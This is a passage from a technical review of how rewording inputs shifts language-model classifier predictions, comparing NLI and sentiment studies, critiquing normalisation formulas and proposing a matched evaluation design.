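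They also show how much the measuring conditions matter. Their TV of 0.586 between two engines running the same model came from scoring responses in the same batches that had generated them. Scoring the same responses in batches of 256 gave 0.363, and batches of 1,024 gave 0.423. Letting the engines choose from the 100 most probable tokens instead of the top 5 lowered the TV from 0.86 to 0.45. The engines' built-in scoring functions were also unreliable. SGLang's function assigned zero probability to 37% of the responses that SGLang had just written.

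The same calculation would work for one model given two wordings of a prompt, but it would count "The review is positive" and "This review is positive" as different responses. Each label depends only on the response, so the TV between the labels cannot exceed the TV between the full responses. But it can be much smaller, and the TV between long responses can be near 1 even when the labels don't change.

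### Grammar, typing errors and dialect

The second part of *PARSE* is closer to ordinary classification. The three models rated whether 1,411 ways of sharing a student's information were acceptable, on a five-point scale from "strongly unacceptable" to "strongly acceptable". Lacalamita then changed the grammar, added typing errors or rewrote the text in another dialect, leaving the instructions the same. DeepSeek-7B gave a usable rating for only 207 of the original texts, so its results mean little. For the other two models, the table gives the share of texts whose rating changed and the average change in points:

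| Change | GPT-4o-mini: share | GPT-4o-mini: average | Llama 3.2: share | Llama 3.2: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary "be" dropped | 0.072 | +0.04 | 0.096 | −0.02 |
| Prepositions dropped | 0.133 | −0.05 | 0.190 | −0.06 |
| Letters swapped | 0.152 | −0.01 | 0.422 | −0.60 |
| Spaces misplaced | 0.429 | −0.40 | 0.905 | −2.13 |
| Indian English | 0.305 | +0.23 | 0.397 | +0.35 |
| African American Vernacular English | 0.417 | −0.67 | 0.789 | −1.40 |
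| Gen Z slang | 0.478 | −0.51 | 0.787 | −1.43 |

Every share in the table is statistically significant, but the test only checks whether the share is above zero. Any variation between runs would produce that result even if the text had not changed. Lacalamita measured the noise floor for the film requests but not for these ratings, and the film results showed that the models do not always give the same answer at temperature zero. GPT-4o-mini changed 15% of its ratings after letters were swapped, but some or all of those changes could be noise, especially since the average rating hardly moved.

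The average changes are better evidence, because random changes in opposite directions cancel out. Misplaced spaces and two of the three dialects made both models clearly stricter, while Indian English made them more lenient. Llama's figure for misplaced spaces comes only from the 60% of texts for which it still gave a usable rating.

However, a real shift is not always an error. The slang version of one text asks whether it is "chill" for classmates to "spill the tea" about a student's attendance. "Spill the tea" means to gossip, and a reader could reasonably find gossiping less acceptable than sharing a record.

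## Comparing natural language inference with sentiment classification

When researchers reworded inputs from a standard NLI dataset in 2024, classifiers changed at least one answer on 12.9% of them. In 2026, sentiment classifiers changed their label on 11.5–17.7% of reworded reviews. These figures count different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two tasks are about equally sensitive to paraphrase. Neither study reports how far predictions moved on average across all its paraphrases.

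### NLI classifiers from before 2025

The 12.9% comes from Arakelyan and colleagues, who tested six classifiers built on BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, language models from 2019 and 2020. All six were trained on Multi-Genre NLI (MNLI), a dataset covering many kinds of text. The tests also used SNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose creators collected examples in three rounds to make strong models fail.

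The language model Flan-T5-XL reworded each hypothesis until it had five versions that the classifier under test accepted as equivalent. The premise stayed the same. Arakelyan and colleagues kept only the inputs that the classifier had first labelled correctly, and they counted an input as changed if any of its five paraphrases changed the label. The last column of the table is an average over the six classifiers:

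| Dataset | Accuracy on the originals | Inputs with at least one flip in five |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87–91% | 12.9% |
| SNLI | 84–89% | 16.5% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 35–53% | 41.3% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 27–35% | 48.5% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 27–39% | 48.2% |

On most of ANLI, the classifiers did little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Many of the correct answers were probably lucky, and rewording the input can easily change a lucky answer. The samples were also small. RoBERTa's 27% accuracy on the second round left only 270 of 1,000 inputs. The ANLI rates are therefore weak evidence about the effect of wording, although they show how much the choice of dataset matters within a single task.

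A stricter count, meant to capture only switches between entailment and contradiction, gave 6.6% on MNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues concluded that more than half of the label changes went to the opposite label, but their rule also counts every change away from "neutral", which has no opposite. Among MNLI inputs labelled entailment, 13.4% changed at least once, but only 2.8% (about a fifth of those that changed) switched to contradiction. Among those labelled contradiction, 11.2% changed and 3.7% (about a third of those that changed) switched to entailment.

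Much of the 0.51 gap in JSD between flipped and unflipped predictions comes from grouping the paraphrases by whether they changed the predicted label. Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.80 both before and after a flip, and the other two labels share the rest equally. The JSD is then 0.45 bits, whatever caused the flip, and with a top probability of 0.90 it is 0.67 bits. A gap of 0.51 is therefore about what any flip between two fairly confident answers would produce.

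The gap is also a poor guide to the average shift, which depends on how common flips are. A gap of 0.51 would add only 0.014 to the average JSD if 2.7% of MNLI pairs flipped, and 0.066 if 12.9% did. The rest of the average would come from the unflipped pairs, which are the great majority.

Verma and colleagues' results are a useful check because people had read the paraphrases. On 1,126 two-label examples from RTE, with one paraphrase each, RoBERTa changed 8.0% of its predictions and GPT-3 changed 10.1%. Higher accuracy did not guarantee greater stability, since GPT-3 was more accurate than BERT (80.9% against 72.1%) but changed slightly more of its predictions.

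RoBERTa changed 5.5% of the predictions that had been right and 20.9% of those that had been wrong. With an accuracy of 83.8%, this gives an overall rate of 8.0%. Keeping only the correct answers, as Arakelyan and colleagues did, would have lowered RoBERTa's rate on this dataset by almost a third.

### Reworded reviews

Shroff took 5,000 Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative, and had two small language models rewrite each one once, with a prompt to keep the polarity and the key points. The two classifiers were a version of RoBERTa trained on tweets and VADER, which scores text using a list of words and fixed rules.

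| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | On paraphrases by Qwen3.5-4B | On paraphrases by Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.2% | 88.0% | 86.0% |
| VADER | 70.1% | 73.4% | 68.4% |

Across these four combinations of classifier and paraphraser, between 11.5% and 17.7% of the labels changed. The rate was lowest for RoBERTa on Qwen's paraphrases, where 573 labels changed and accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points.

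Shroff describes the 573 changes as 291 improvements and 282 losses, which cannot be right. Those counts would give a net gain of nine reviews, or 0.2 points, but a rise of 5.8 points on 5,000 reviews is a net gain of about 290. Shroff probably took the net gain, 291, as the number of improvements and subtracted it from 573 to get the losses. If every change turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong, there were 432 improvements and 141 losses.

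Even those figures are uncertain, because the RoBERTa classifier has a third label, "neutral", while Yelp's labels are only positive and negative. If the prediction for a negative review changes from "neutral" to "positive", it is still wrong. Each such change reduces the possible number of both improvements and losses.

The excess of improvements suggests that the paraphrases pushed predictions in a consistent direction. Shroff's explanation is that the rewriting removed stylistic quirks of the reviews that had confused a classifier trained on short, informal tweets. The paraphrases may also have expressed the sentiment more clearly than the original reviews. An instruction to preserve polarity allows "not great" to become "disappointing", and no human raters compared the strength of feeling in the two versions. Some of the 11.5% could therefore be a correct response to stronger words.

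### Converting one rate into the other

The NLI study counts an input if any of five paraphrases flips its label, while the sentiment study tests one paraphrase per review. Converting between the two requires knowing how flips cluster. If five paraphrases flip the same inputs every time, the any-of-five rate equals the rate for single pairs. If no input flips more than once, it is five times as high. Between these extremes, we can assume that every input has the same chance *f* of flipping and that its paraphrases flip independently:

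any-of-five rate = 1 − (1 − f)⁵

For *f* = 0.115 this gives 1 − 0.885⁵ = 0.46.

| | Share of pairs that flip | Any-of-five rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.6–12.9%; 2.7% if independent | 12.9% (measured) |
| SNLI | 3.3–16.5%; 3.6% if independent | 16.5% (measured) |
| ANLI, round 2 | 9.7–48.5%; 12.4% if independent | 48.5% (measured) |
| Yelp, lowest rate | 11.5% (measured) | 11.5–57.5%; 46% if independent |
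| Yelp, highest rate | 17.7% (measured) | 17.7–88.5%; 62% if independent |

Judging by the counting rule alone, the sentiment classifiers probably changed their labels more often than the MNLI classifiers, although the figures of 12.9% and 11.5% give a different impression. The ANLI classifiers could have changed theirs more or less often than the sentiment classifiers.

In practice, flips are not independent, since an input near a decision boundary is likely to flip more than once. Faghih and colleagues show how far two flip rates can differ on the same data. They gave GPT-3.5 factual questions in several wordings and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For 21.8% of the questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade, and for 39.8%, at least two wordings received different grades.

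The two studies also selected inputs and paraphrases differently. The NLI study removed inputs that the classifier got wrong, and its equivalence check removed paraphrases that the classifier had trouble processing. Both choices lower its flip rate, and the sentiment study made neither. A lower rate for MNLI could therefore come entirely from these choices.

### Labels and texts

NLI usually has three labels and sentiment often has two. TV has a maximum of 1 in both cases, but merging labels can reduce it and never increase it, because movement between the merged labels is no longer counted. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared labels assigned by a group of models with labels assigned by people. For the same models, the TV was 0.49 with detailed categories and 0.32 with broad ones.

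The RTE results also miss some changes in prediction. All the classifiers except GPT-3 had learned three labels from MNLI, and Verma and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed". Their 8.0% therefore excludes paraphrases that moved a prediction between those two labels. Two-label sentiment results similarly omit changes into and out of "neutral".

Total variation (TV) is the safer measure for comparing the two tasks, with the Wasserstein distance as an extra result for sentiment. The Wasserstein distance suits sentiment because it accounts for the order of the labels, but using it there and TV for NLI would put the tasks on different scales. With neighbouring sentiment labels 1 apart, the Wasserstein distance can reach 2. If we halve it to get a maximum of 1, moving 0.20 of probability from positive to neutral scores 0.10, while moving 0.20 from entailment to neutral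 scores 0.20 under TV.

The amount of rewording also differs. Arakelyan and colleagues reworded one short hypothesis but not the premise, whereas Shroff had whole reviews rewritten. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that the responses to an original and its paraphrase had less in common when a larger percentage of the tokens had changed. Predictions should therefore move more in a study that rewrites more of each text, whatever the task.

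The same paper contains a real case in which flip rates and distances rank two models in opposite orders. It reports the effect of each change to a text relative to a baseline, the insertion of a fixed sentence. On one task, a change labelled "uncertain" raised the flip rate by 0.12 for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.08 for the larger 70B model, but raised the JSD by 0.021 for the 8B model and by 0.051 for the 70B. With 100 examples, the difference in flips is only about four cases, but the two measures could also rank tasks in opposite orders.

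Some inputs have no single correct label, and the share of these can differ between datasets. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's MNLI predictions that counted as errors and found some ambiguity in every one. In sentiment classification, reviews that mix praise with complaints are similarly ambiguous. The margin between the top two labels is naturally small on such inputs, so a dataset with more of them will tend to show more flips.

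### How confidence changes the distance

Paraphrases, like numerical noise, change a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1, even if the underlying scores change equally. With two labels, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

where *g* is the gap between the two scores. Suppose a paraphrase changes the gap by 1. If the original gap was 0, the probability moves from 0.50 to 0.73, a TV of 0.23. If the original probability was 0.98, the gap was 3.89. Reducing it to 2.89 gives a probability of 0.95, a TV of only 0.03. The same change in the scores produces a distance seven times as large for the uncertain input.

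This saturation affects comparisons between tasks. If a sentiment classifier gives most reviews a probability near 0.98 and an NLI classifier often gives its top label 0.60, the NLI predictions will move further even if wording affects both sets of scores equally. Users of the two systems would notice this difference in D, but it comes from how close the inputs are to a decision boundary, and a sentiment dataset full of lukewarm reviews could reverse it.

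The mix of inputs can have a large effect on flip rates. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* reports that one medical image model had a flip rate of 12.1% across all its answers, 5.7% without the most uncertain fifth, and 1.6% for the most certain 21%. The model and the paraphrases were the same throughout, so the change in inputs alone produced the sevenfold difference.

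We can't correct for this in either of the two main studies. The NLI classifiers were highly confident on average about the originals they labelled correctly. The RoBERTa sentiment classifier gave its top label a probability below 0.6 on 14% of the Yelp reviews and was right on only 41% of those. We don't know how many of the 573 changed labels came from that uncertain group.

### Studies that ran both tasks

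Running both tasks through one pipeline removes some of these differences. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run both tasks this way with current models and report distances between output distributions. The two closest studies use older models and report accuracy or failure rates.

In January 2026, *Stochastic CHAOS* compared 17 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 2 and 3, on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. Two of the tasks were MNLI, which tests natural language inference, and SST-2, which involves classifying a sentence as positive or negative. Each test set had a paraphrased version, a version with small changes such as synonyms, and a version reworded to confuse a classifier. The robustness ratio is the average accuracy on these three versions divided by the accuracy on the originals, so a ratio of 1 means no average loss of accuracy.

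The models answered either by greedy decoding or by a majority vote over ten samples. Here are some of the results:

| Model and decoding | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, ten samples | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Mixtral-8×22B, ten samples | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, ten samples | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Vicuna-7B, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Vicuna-7B, greedy | 0.83 | 0.85–0.87 |

Sentiment classification looks more robust than NLI for the first two models and less robust for Mixtral-8×7B. For Vicuna-7B, which task looks more robust depends on the decoding method. If one task were inherently much more sensitive than the other, we would expect the order to be more consistent across models and decoding methods.

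The ratio is also biased towards the task with fewer labels. A model that was 90% accurate on both original datasets but guessed on the reworded versions would score 0.33/0.90 = 0.37 on MNLI and 0.50/0.90 = 0.56 on SST-2. The ratio also pools ordinary paraphrases with deliberately confusing ones, and it measures accuracy rather than how often the model's answers change.

Some of the details are also doubtful. If a model replies with a bare label, the most common of ten samples should nearly always be the label that greedy decoding picks. The two ratios should then be almost equal, but for GPT-4o they differ by up to 0.16. The text for Llama 3 8B gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 over the four tasks, but then lists 0.80 and 0.86 for two of them.

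In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used metamorphic testing, a software testing method that checks whether the outputs for two related inputs have the relationship they should have, without needing correct labels. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 on 36 such relationships, changing the input text but never the instructions. In one case, GPT-4 answered "neutral" to an NLI problem and "entailment" to its paraphrase.

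*LLMORPH* (2026), a description of the testing tool, lists SNLI and SST-2 among the four datasets. The average failure rate was 18% over about 561,000 tests. The rate varied with the rule and the task but little between the three models. The variation between tasks could mean that some are more sensitive than others, or that the automatic changes altered the correct answer more often in some tasks.

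The second explanation is a serious possibility. Cho and colleagues read 937 of the reported failures and judged only about 60% of them to be real. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the rule and task. If NLI had a reported failure rate of 20% and 10% of those failures were false alarms, while sentiment classification had a rate of 25% and 70% were false alarms, the real failure rates would be 18% and 7.5%, reversing the order.

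Many of the rules were not paraphrases. Some swapped characters, and others made changes that should alter the output, such as adding "not" to a sentence. Only rules that apply to both tasks and preserve the correct label in each are useful for comparing the tasks.

### Testing the proposed corrections

Several formulas promise to put different tasks on one scale. Simple examples show what each one corrects and what it leaves out.

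A chance correction allows for the agreement that would occur if predictions had nothing to do with the input. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, describe earlier work on instruction paraphrases that used one called Fleiss' kappa. It has the form

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose the labels agree on 90% of pairs. With three equally common labels, C is 0.33 and κ is 0.85. With two equally common labels, C is 0.50 and κ is 0.80. If 90% of the reviews are positive, C is 0.82 and κ falls to 0.44. The correction accounts for the number of labels but makes the result depend heavily on their balance. A classifier would appear much more sensitive on a set of mostly positive reviews, even with the same flip rate.

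For distances, the equivalent is to divide D by a shuffled distance, which compares the prediction for each original with the prediction for a paraphrase of a different input. The ratio measures how much wording affects predictions relative to content. It depends on label balance in the same way, because two random inputs from a dataset with imbalanced labels usually have similar predictions.

Dividing by a measured baseline raises the question of which baseline to use. The figures for the German debates include the TV between two groups of people and the TV for a randomised model:

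| | Detailed categories | Broad categories |
|---|---|---|
| Models against people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| People against people | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Randomised model against people | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Models divided by randomised model | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Models divided by people | 1.09 | 1.68 |

The models did better with broad categories relative to the randomised model, but worse relative to people. Both ratios are legitimate, but they measure different things, and an evaluator who calculates both could choose whichever gives the ranking they prefer.

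Subtracting uncertainty is another proposal. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, define a score for each input as

score = S − λH

where S is the average distance between the original and its reworded versions, H is the entropy of the original prediction and λ is a constant. A positive score indicates a prediction that moves more than its uncertainty would suggest. This can help to find confident predictions that are nevertheless unstable.

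The score depends too much on λ to be a good way of comparing tasks. Suppose one task has an average distance of 0.10 and an entropy of 0.6, and another has 0.05 and 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.04 and 0.03, so the first task looks worse. With λ = 0.2, they are −0.02 and 0.01, so the second looks worse. The maximum entropy also grows with the number of labels, so the deduction can be larger for three-label NLI than for two-label sentiment classification.

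Hiremath and Hiremath also present the score as part of an upper limit on the risk under the worst rewording. They first derive a limit from the largest distance over all rewordings, then replace that distance with the average. The average is never larger than the maximum, so this step lowers the limit without justification. The score therefore has no proven link to worst-case risk that would favour it over D.

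Log-odds avoid saturation. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the absolute change in log(p_yes) − log(p_no). For a two-label classifier, this difference is the gap *g*. In the earlier example, both paraphrases shift the log-odds by 1, whether the probability started at 0.50 or 0.98. This is the right measure of how strongly wording affects a model's scores.

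Log-odds can change a lot even when the change in probability is too small to matter. A fall in probability from 0.99999 to 0.9999 changes the log-odds by 2.3, more than twice as much as a move from 0.50 to 0.73, so a few extremely confident predictions can dominate the average. The change in log-odds also doubles if a classifier's scores are all twice as large, so the measure doesn't remove differences in scale between classifiers. With three labels there are several log-odds, and the evaluator has to choose which to compare.

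Comparing inputs with similar margins deals with confidence more directly. In this invented example, the evaluator divides the inputs of each task into two groups:

| Margin | Share of NLI inputs | Average TV, NLI | Share of sentiment inputs | Average TV, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 40% | 0.20 | 10% | 0.22 |
| 0.5 or above | 60% | 0.03 | 90% | 0.04 |
| All inputs | 100% | 0.098 | 100% | 0.058 |

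Overall, NLI predictions move much further than sentiment predictions, but within each group, sentiment predictions move slightly further. When the two groups are given equal weight in both tasks, the averages are 0.115 for NLI and 0.130 for sentiment. The results should include both the overall figures, which describe what users of the two systems would experience, and the weighted ones, which show that borderline inputs explain the difference.

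Grouping inputs by the model's margin on the original wording introduces a small bias. Some inputs have a high margin only because that wording suited the model, and their paraphrases will tend to have lower margins. Grouping inputs by the margin on an extra paraphrase, used only for this purpose, avoids treating the original differently from the paraphrase being tested.

### A matched comparison

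No formula can repair a comparison in which the texts, paraphrases and counting rules all differ. A new study could match them in advance:

1. **Use the same model and method for both tasks.** The evaluator reads or samples the label probabilities in the same way and gives the same number of worked examples in each prompt. Madaan and colleagues found that language models without chat training performed poorly on most NLI datasets with no examples and much better with one. The instructions must also list the correct labels, a condition that the RTE prompts of Errica and colleagues often broke.

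2. **Test both tasks on the same texts.** A restaurant review can serve as the premise of an NLI problem with the hypothesis "The reviewer liked the restaurant". Entailment, neutral and contradiction then correspond to positive, neutral and negative. Suppose rewording a review changes the sentiment prediction from (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) to (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and the NLI prediction from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.45, 0.48, 0.07). The TVs are 0.10 and 0.25. The text and its paraphrase are the same, so the difference must come from how the model handles the two questions.

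3. **Add several ordinary datasets for each task.** A fixed hypothesis about liking a restaurant is easier than most NLI problems. The gap between 12.9% on MNLI and 48.5% on ANLI also shows that one dataset cannot represent a task. If the datasets within each task differ more than the tasks do, the results don't support a general ranking.

4. **Match the paraphrases.** The same generator should make the same kinds of change to a similar percentage of the words. In ordinary NLI problems, the evaluator should report results for the premise, the hypothesis and both together. People should check a sample from each task, because the share of faulty paraphrases may differ between them.

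5. **Keep every input and average over pairs.** Dropping wrong answers removes more inputs from the harder task. The main result for each task should be the average TV, with the share of pairs that flip alongside it. Any comparison of any-of-K rates needs the same K for both tasks.

6. **Equalise the labels after the run.** Adding the probabilities of "neutral" and "contradiction" gives a two-label NLI result without a new prompt, and adding "neutral" and "negative" does the same for sentiment. The evaluator should report the three-label and two-label results, since the ranking may depend on the choice.

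7. **Check confidence.** Temperature scaling divides a classifier's scores by a constant, chosen so that its probabilities match its accuracy on labelled examples. Applying it to each task leaves the top labels unchanged and reduces differences that come only from overconfidence. The evaluator can then compare inputs with similar margins.

8. **Measure noise separately for each task.** The noise floor will usually differ between the tasks, so one floor cannot serve for both.

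9. **Choose the sample size for the difference between tasks.** If the average distance per input has a standard deviation of 0.12, then 500 different inputs for each task give the difference a standard error of 0.12 × √(2/500) = 0.0076. That is enough to detect a true difference of about 0.02 in average TV with 80% probability. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 2,260 inputs per task. Using the same reviews for both tasks usually requires fewer, because the evaluator can calculate the difference for each review.

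## Deciding whether a measured shift is a fault

A classifier that gives every text the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) has a paraphrase distance of zero but is useless. A large distance isn't always a fault either, because the paraphrase may have moved the prediction towards the correct label. An evaluator therefore has to consider the distance together with the classifier's accuracy and the direction its predictions moved.

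### Stable but useless classifiers

Near-constant classifiers occur in real studies. Srikanth and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier to choose the likelier of two explanations for a story. It had perfect paraphrastic consistency and 52% accuracy, about what a model would score by always picking the same option. On a different task, their RoBERTa models gave every problem the same answer when trained on 5% or less of the available examples. With more examples, accuracy rose and consistency fell, so a distance that grows during training can be a sign that the model is learning.

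Faghih and colleagues tested models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and compared each model's grade on the original wording with its most common grade across wordings. The two grades differed least often for Qwen-2.5-7B (1.8% of questions) and Llama-3.1-8B (2.6%), but both models answered fewer than 1% of the original questions correctly and, in a smaller sample, declined to answer at least 95%. GPT-4.1's grades differed on 14% of questions, but it answered 38% of the originals correctly.

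If a test set has no correct labels, the evaluator can detect a constant classifier by checking whether the average TV between its predictions for unrelated texts is near zero. Agreement with other models is a poor substitute for accuracy. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly consistent across wordings but disagreed with the other models more often than they did with one another. Because the questions were about opinions, that disagreement doesn't show that any of the models is faulty.

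### Which way the predictions moved

TV measures how far a prediction moves, but not whether it moves toward the correct label. If an NLI model's probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction change from (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), TV is 0.20 whatever the correct label is. But the probability of the correct label falls by 0.20 if that label is entailment and rises by 0.20 if it is neutral.

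It helps to average these gains and losses separately. If the originals and paraphrases are equally natural, the two averages should be about equal, because either wording could have been the original. A net gain suggests that the paraphrases are easier, as may have happened when sentiment accuracy rose on AI-rewritten reviews. A net loss can mean that the paraphrases are awkward or faulty, or that the model saw the originals in training. Even when a paraphrase corrects an error, the shift is evidence of sensitivity, because the original's wording caused the error.

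Accuracy can stay the same when a model's answers change, because gains and losses can cancel out. Faghih and colleagues scored Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, both by its grade on the original wording and by its most common grade across wordings. Accuracy was 16.9% either way, but the two grades differed on 23% of the questions. Some of those differences may have been between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which doesn't affect accuracy.

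Changes between those two grades can matter. When GPT-3.5 had to write its own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering, its share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%. Faghih and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the share of incorrect answers also rose, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined far less often. Someone who would rather have no answer than a wrong one would prefer the method without paraphrasing.

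Judging whether a shift is a gain or a loss also requires the right label. One example that Nie and colleagues relabelled describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, with the hypothesis that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of 100 new ones chose neutral. If a paraphrase moves a prediction from entailment to neutral here, the shift counts as a loss under the old label and a gain under the new one. The majority label changed in 32% of the examples they took from MNLI, all of which had weak agreement among the original annotators.

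### Does movement predict error?

If predictions move most on the inputs that a model gets wrong, the distance can warn of errors when nobody knows the correct answer. *Mapping from Meaning* tested this with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The model answered each question several times, in one wording or in several. The researchers then measured how widely the answers spread in meaning. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with a wider spread than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing:

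| Answers per question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Six, to one wording | 79.0% | 66.8% |
| Six, to six wordings | 84.9% | 69.6% |
| Twelve, to one wording | 83.5% | 69.2% |
| Twelve, to four wordings | 87.4% | 71.1% |

The spread of six answers to different wordings predicted errors at least as well as the spread of twelve answers to the same wording, so paraphrasing adds information that repeated sampling doesn't provide. The benefit depends on how the spread is measured. With plain entropy, the six-answer score on Natural Questions was about 54% whether or not the wording varied.

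The spread between wordings adds little warning beyond the spread within each wording. With four wordings, the spread between them scored 87.0% on TriviaQA, the spread within them scored 86.9%, and combining the two added almost nothing. The spread between wordings also contains sampling noise, because each wording had only three answers.

Movement cannot reveal an error that the model makes under every wording. The results of Srikanth and colleagues show how common such errors were in older models. If a model has accuracy A and consistency C, the chance that it answers one wording wrongly and another correctly, in that order, is (1 − C)/2. Dividing this by 1 − A gives the share of wrong answers that another wording would correct, and dividing it by A gives the share of right answers that another wording would spoil. The table applies this to problems in which an extra sentence makes a hypothesis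 more or less likely, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Variance due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Curie | 51% | 88% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| RoBERTa | 85% | 90% | 32% | 6% | 38% |
| DeBERTa | 81% | 84% | 41% | 10% | 51% |

About two-thirds of RoBERTa's errors would remain if the wording changed, and a low distance could make those answers look safe. Srikanth and colleagues describe the importance of wording by the share of the variance in correctness that comes from it, shown in the last column. This is different from the share of errors that wording causes. The variance share is lowest for GPT-3 Curie, which was barely better than guessing. The paraphrases could add small details, so some of the changes may not be due to wording alone.

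Faghih and colleagues use two other measures: the share of questions a model answers correctly in at least one wording, and the share it answers correctly in all of them. In some cases the first was about 30 percentage points higher than accuracy on the original wording. They interpret the gap as evidence of knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. That is plausible for free-text answers, which are hard to guess, but in classification lucky guesses produce the same pattern. A model that guesses independently among three labels on each of six wordings is right at least once on 91% of inputs, and right every time on 0.1%.

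### Would people's answers move too?

People's answers are a useful comparison because they also vary. Nie and colleagues had two separate groups of 100 people label the same NLI examples. The average Jensen-Shannon distance between the groups was 0.061 on SNLI and 0.070 on MNLI. Chance alone would produce about 0.06 if the three labels were equally likely. The split of opinion on each example is therefore stable, and the models matched it poorly. The closest model's distance from the human labels was 0.220 on SNLI and 0.306 on MNLI.

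In one example, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. If a paraphrase moves a classifier from one of these labels to the other, the meaning doesn't explain the change, but neither label is clearly wrong. The models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the examples with the most human agreement to about 50% on those with the least. A flip on an example where people agree is therefore stronger evidence of a fault, and it is worth reporting high-agreement and low-agreement examples separately.

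*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested whether people's answers also shift when instructions change. People and five open models followed the same instructions to rate how offensive a text was or name the emotion in it. Each text and set of instructions received ten human answers and 100 answers from each model. The JSD between answers to the original instructions and answers to the changed ones averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models.

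People were not necessarily more sensitive than the models. Li and colleagues warn that having only ten answers can inflate the human figure, and their other results support this. Changing a conjunction in the instructions produced a JSD of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, but no more than 0.10 for any model. No change produced less than 0.29 for people, so most of their 0.32 is probably noise. The variation between changes is better evidence, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Reversing the order of the offensiveness labels, for instance, produced 0.32 for people and between 0.18 and 0.48 for the models.

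Statistical tests found a difference in people's answers for five of the nine changes to the offensiveness instructions and three of the nine changes to the emotion instructions. The two strongest results came from replacing the labels, which changes the task. The weaker results are less certain because the tests treated all answers as independent, even though each person labelled about 20 texts.

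Neither study reworded the text to be classified. An evaluator could get a human baseline for input paraphrases by showing the original to one random group of people and the paraphrase to another, then comparing the groups' labels. The evaluator should calculate the model's distance using the same number of answers per wording, so that noise affects the human and model figures similarly.

### What makes predictions move

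Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, trace the shift through a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states for two wordings at some layer. The gradient describes how quickly the log-probability of an answer changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the two states are close together, then approximately

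|change in log-probability| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. They tested 11 models with up to four billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones, and the upper limit grew with it. Within each model family, a higher average limit went with a higher PromptSensiScore.

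Liu and Chu conclude that language models push wordings with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier draws pictures of the same class together. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the image vectors to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, while a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. A high limit on the change in a prediction also doesn't mean that the change is large. If the gradient is (1, 0) and the hidden states differ by (0, 70), the limit is 70 but the approximate change is zero. The approximation is also least reliable when the hidden states are far apart.

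In one experiment, forcing the hidden states for two wordings to match at one layer reduced the model's sensitivity to paraphrasing. This confirms that the difference in output passes through those states, but it doesn't explain why training leaves them so far apart.

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine combinations of words instead. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner. To measure the effect of a combination, they mask words and record the log-odds of the correct answer. Suppose the log-odds are 2.0 with both words visible, 0.3 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 0.1 with neither. The effect of the combination is 2.0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.6. The effects of all combinations add up to the model's output.

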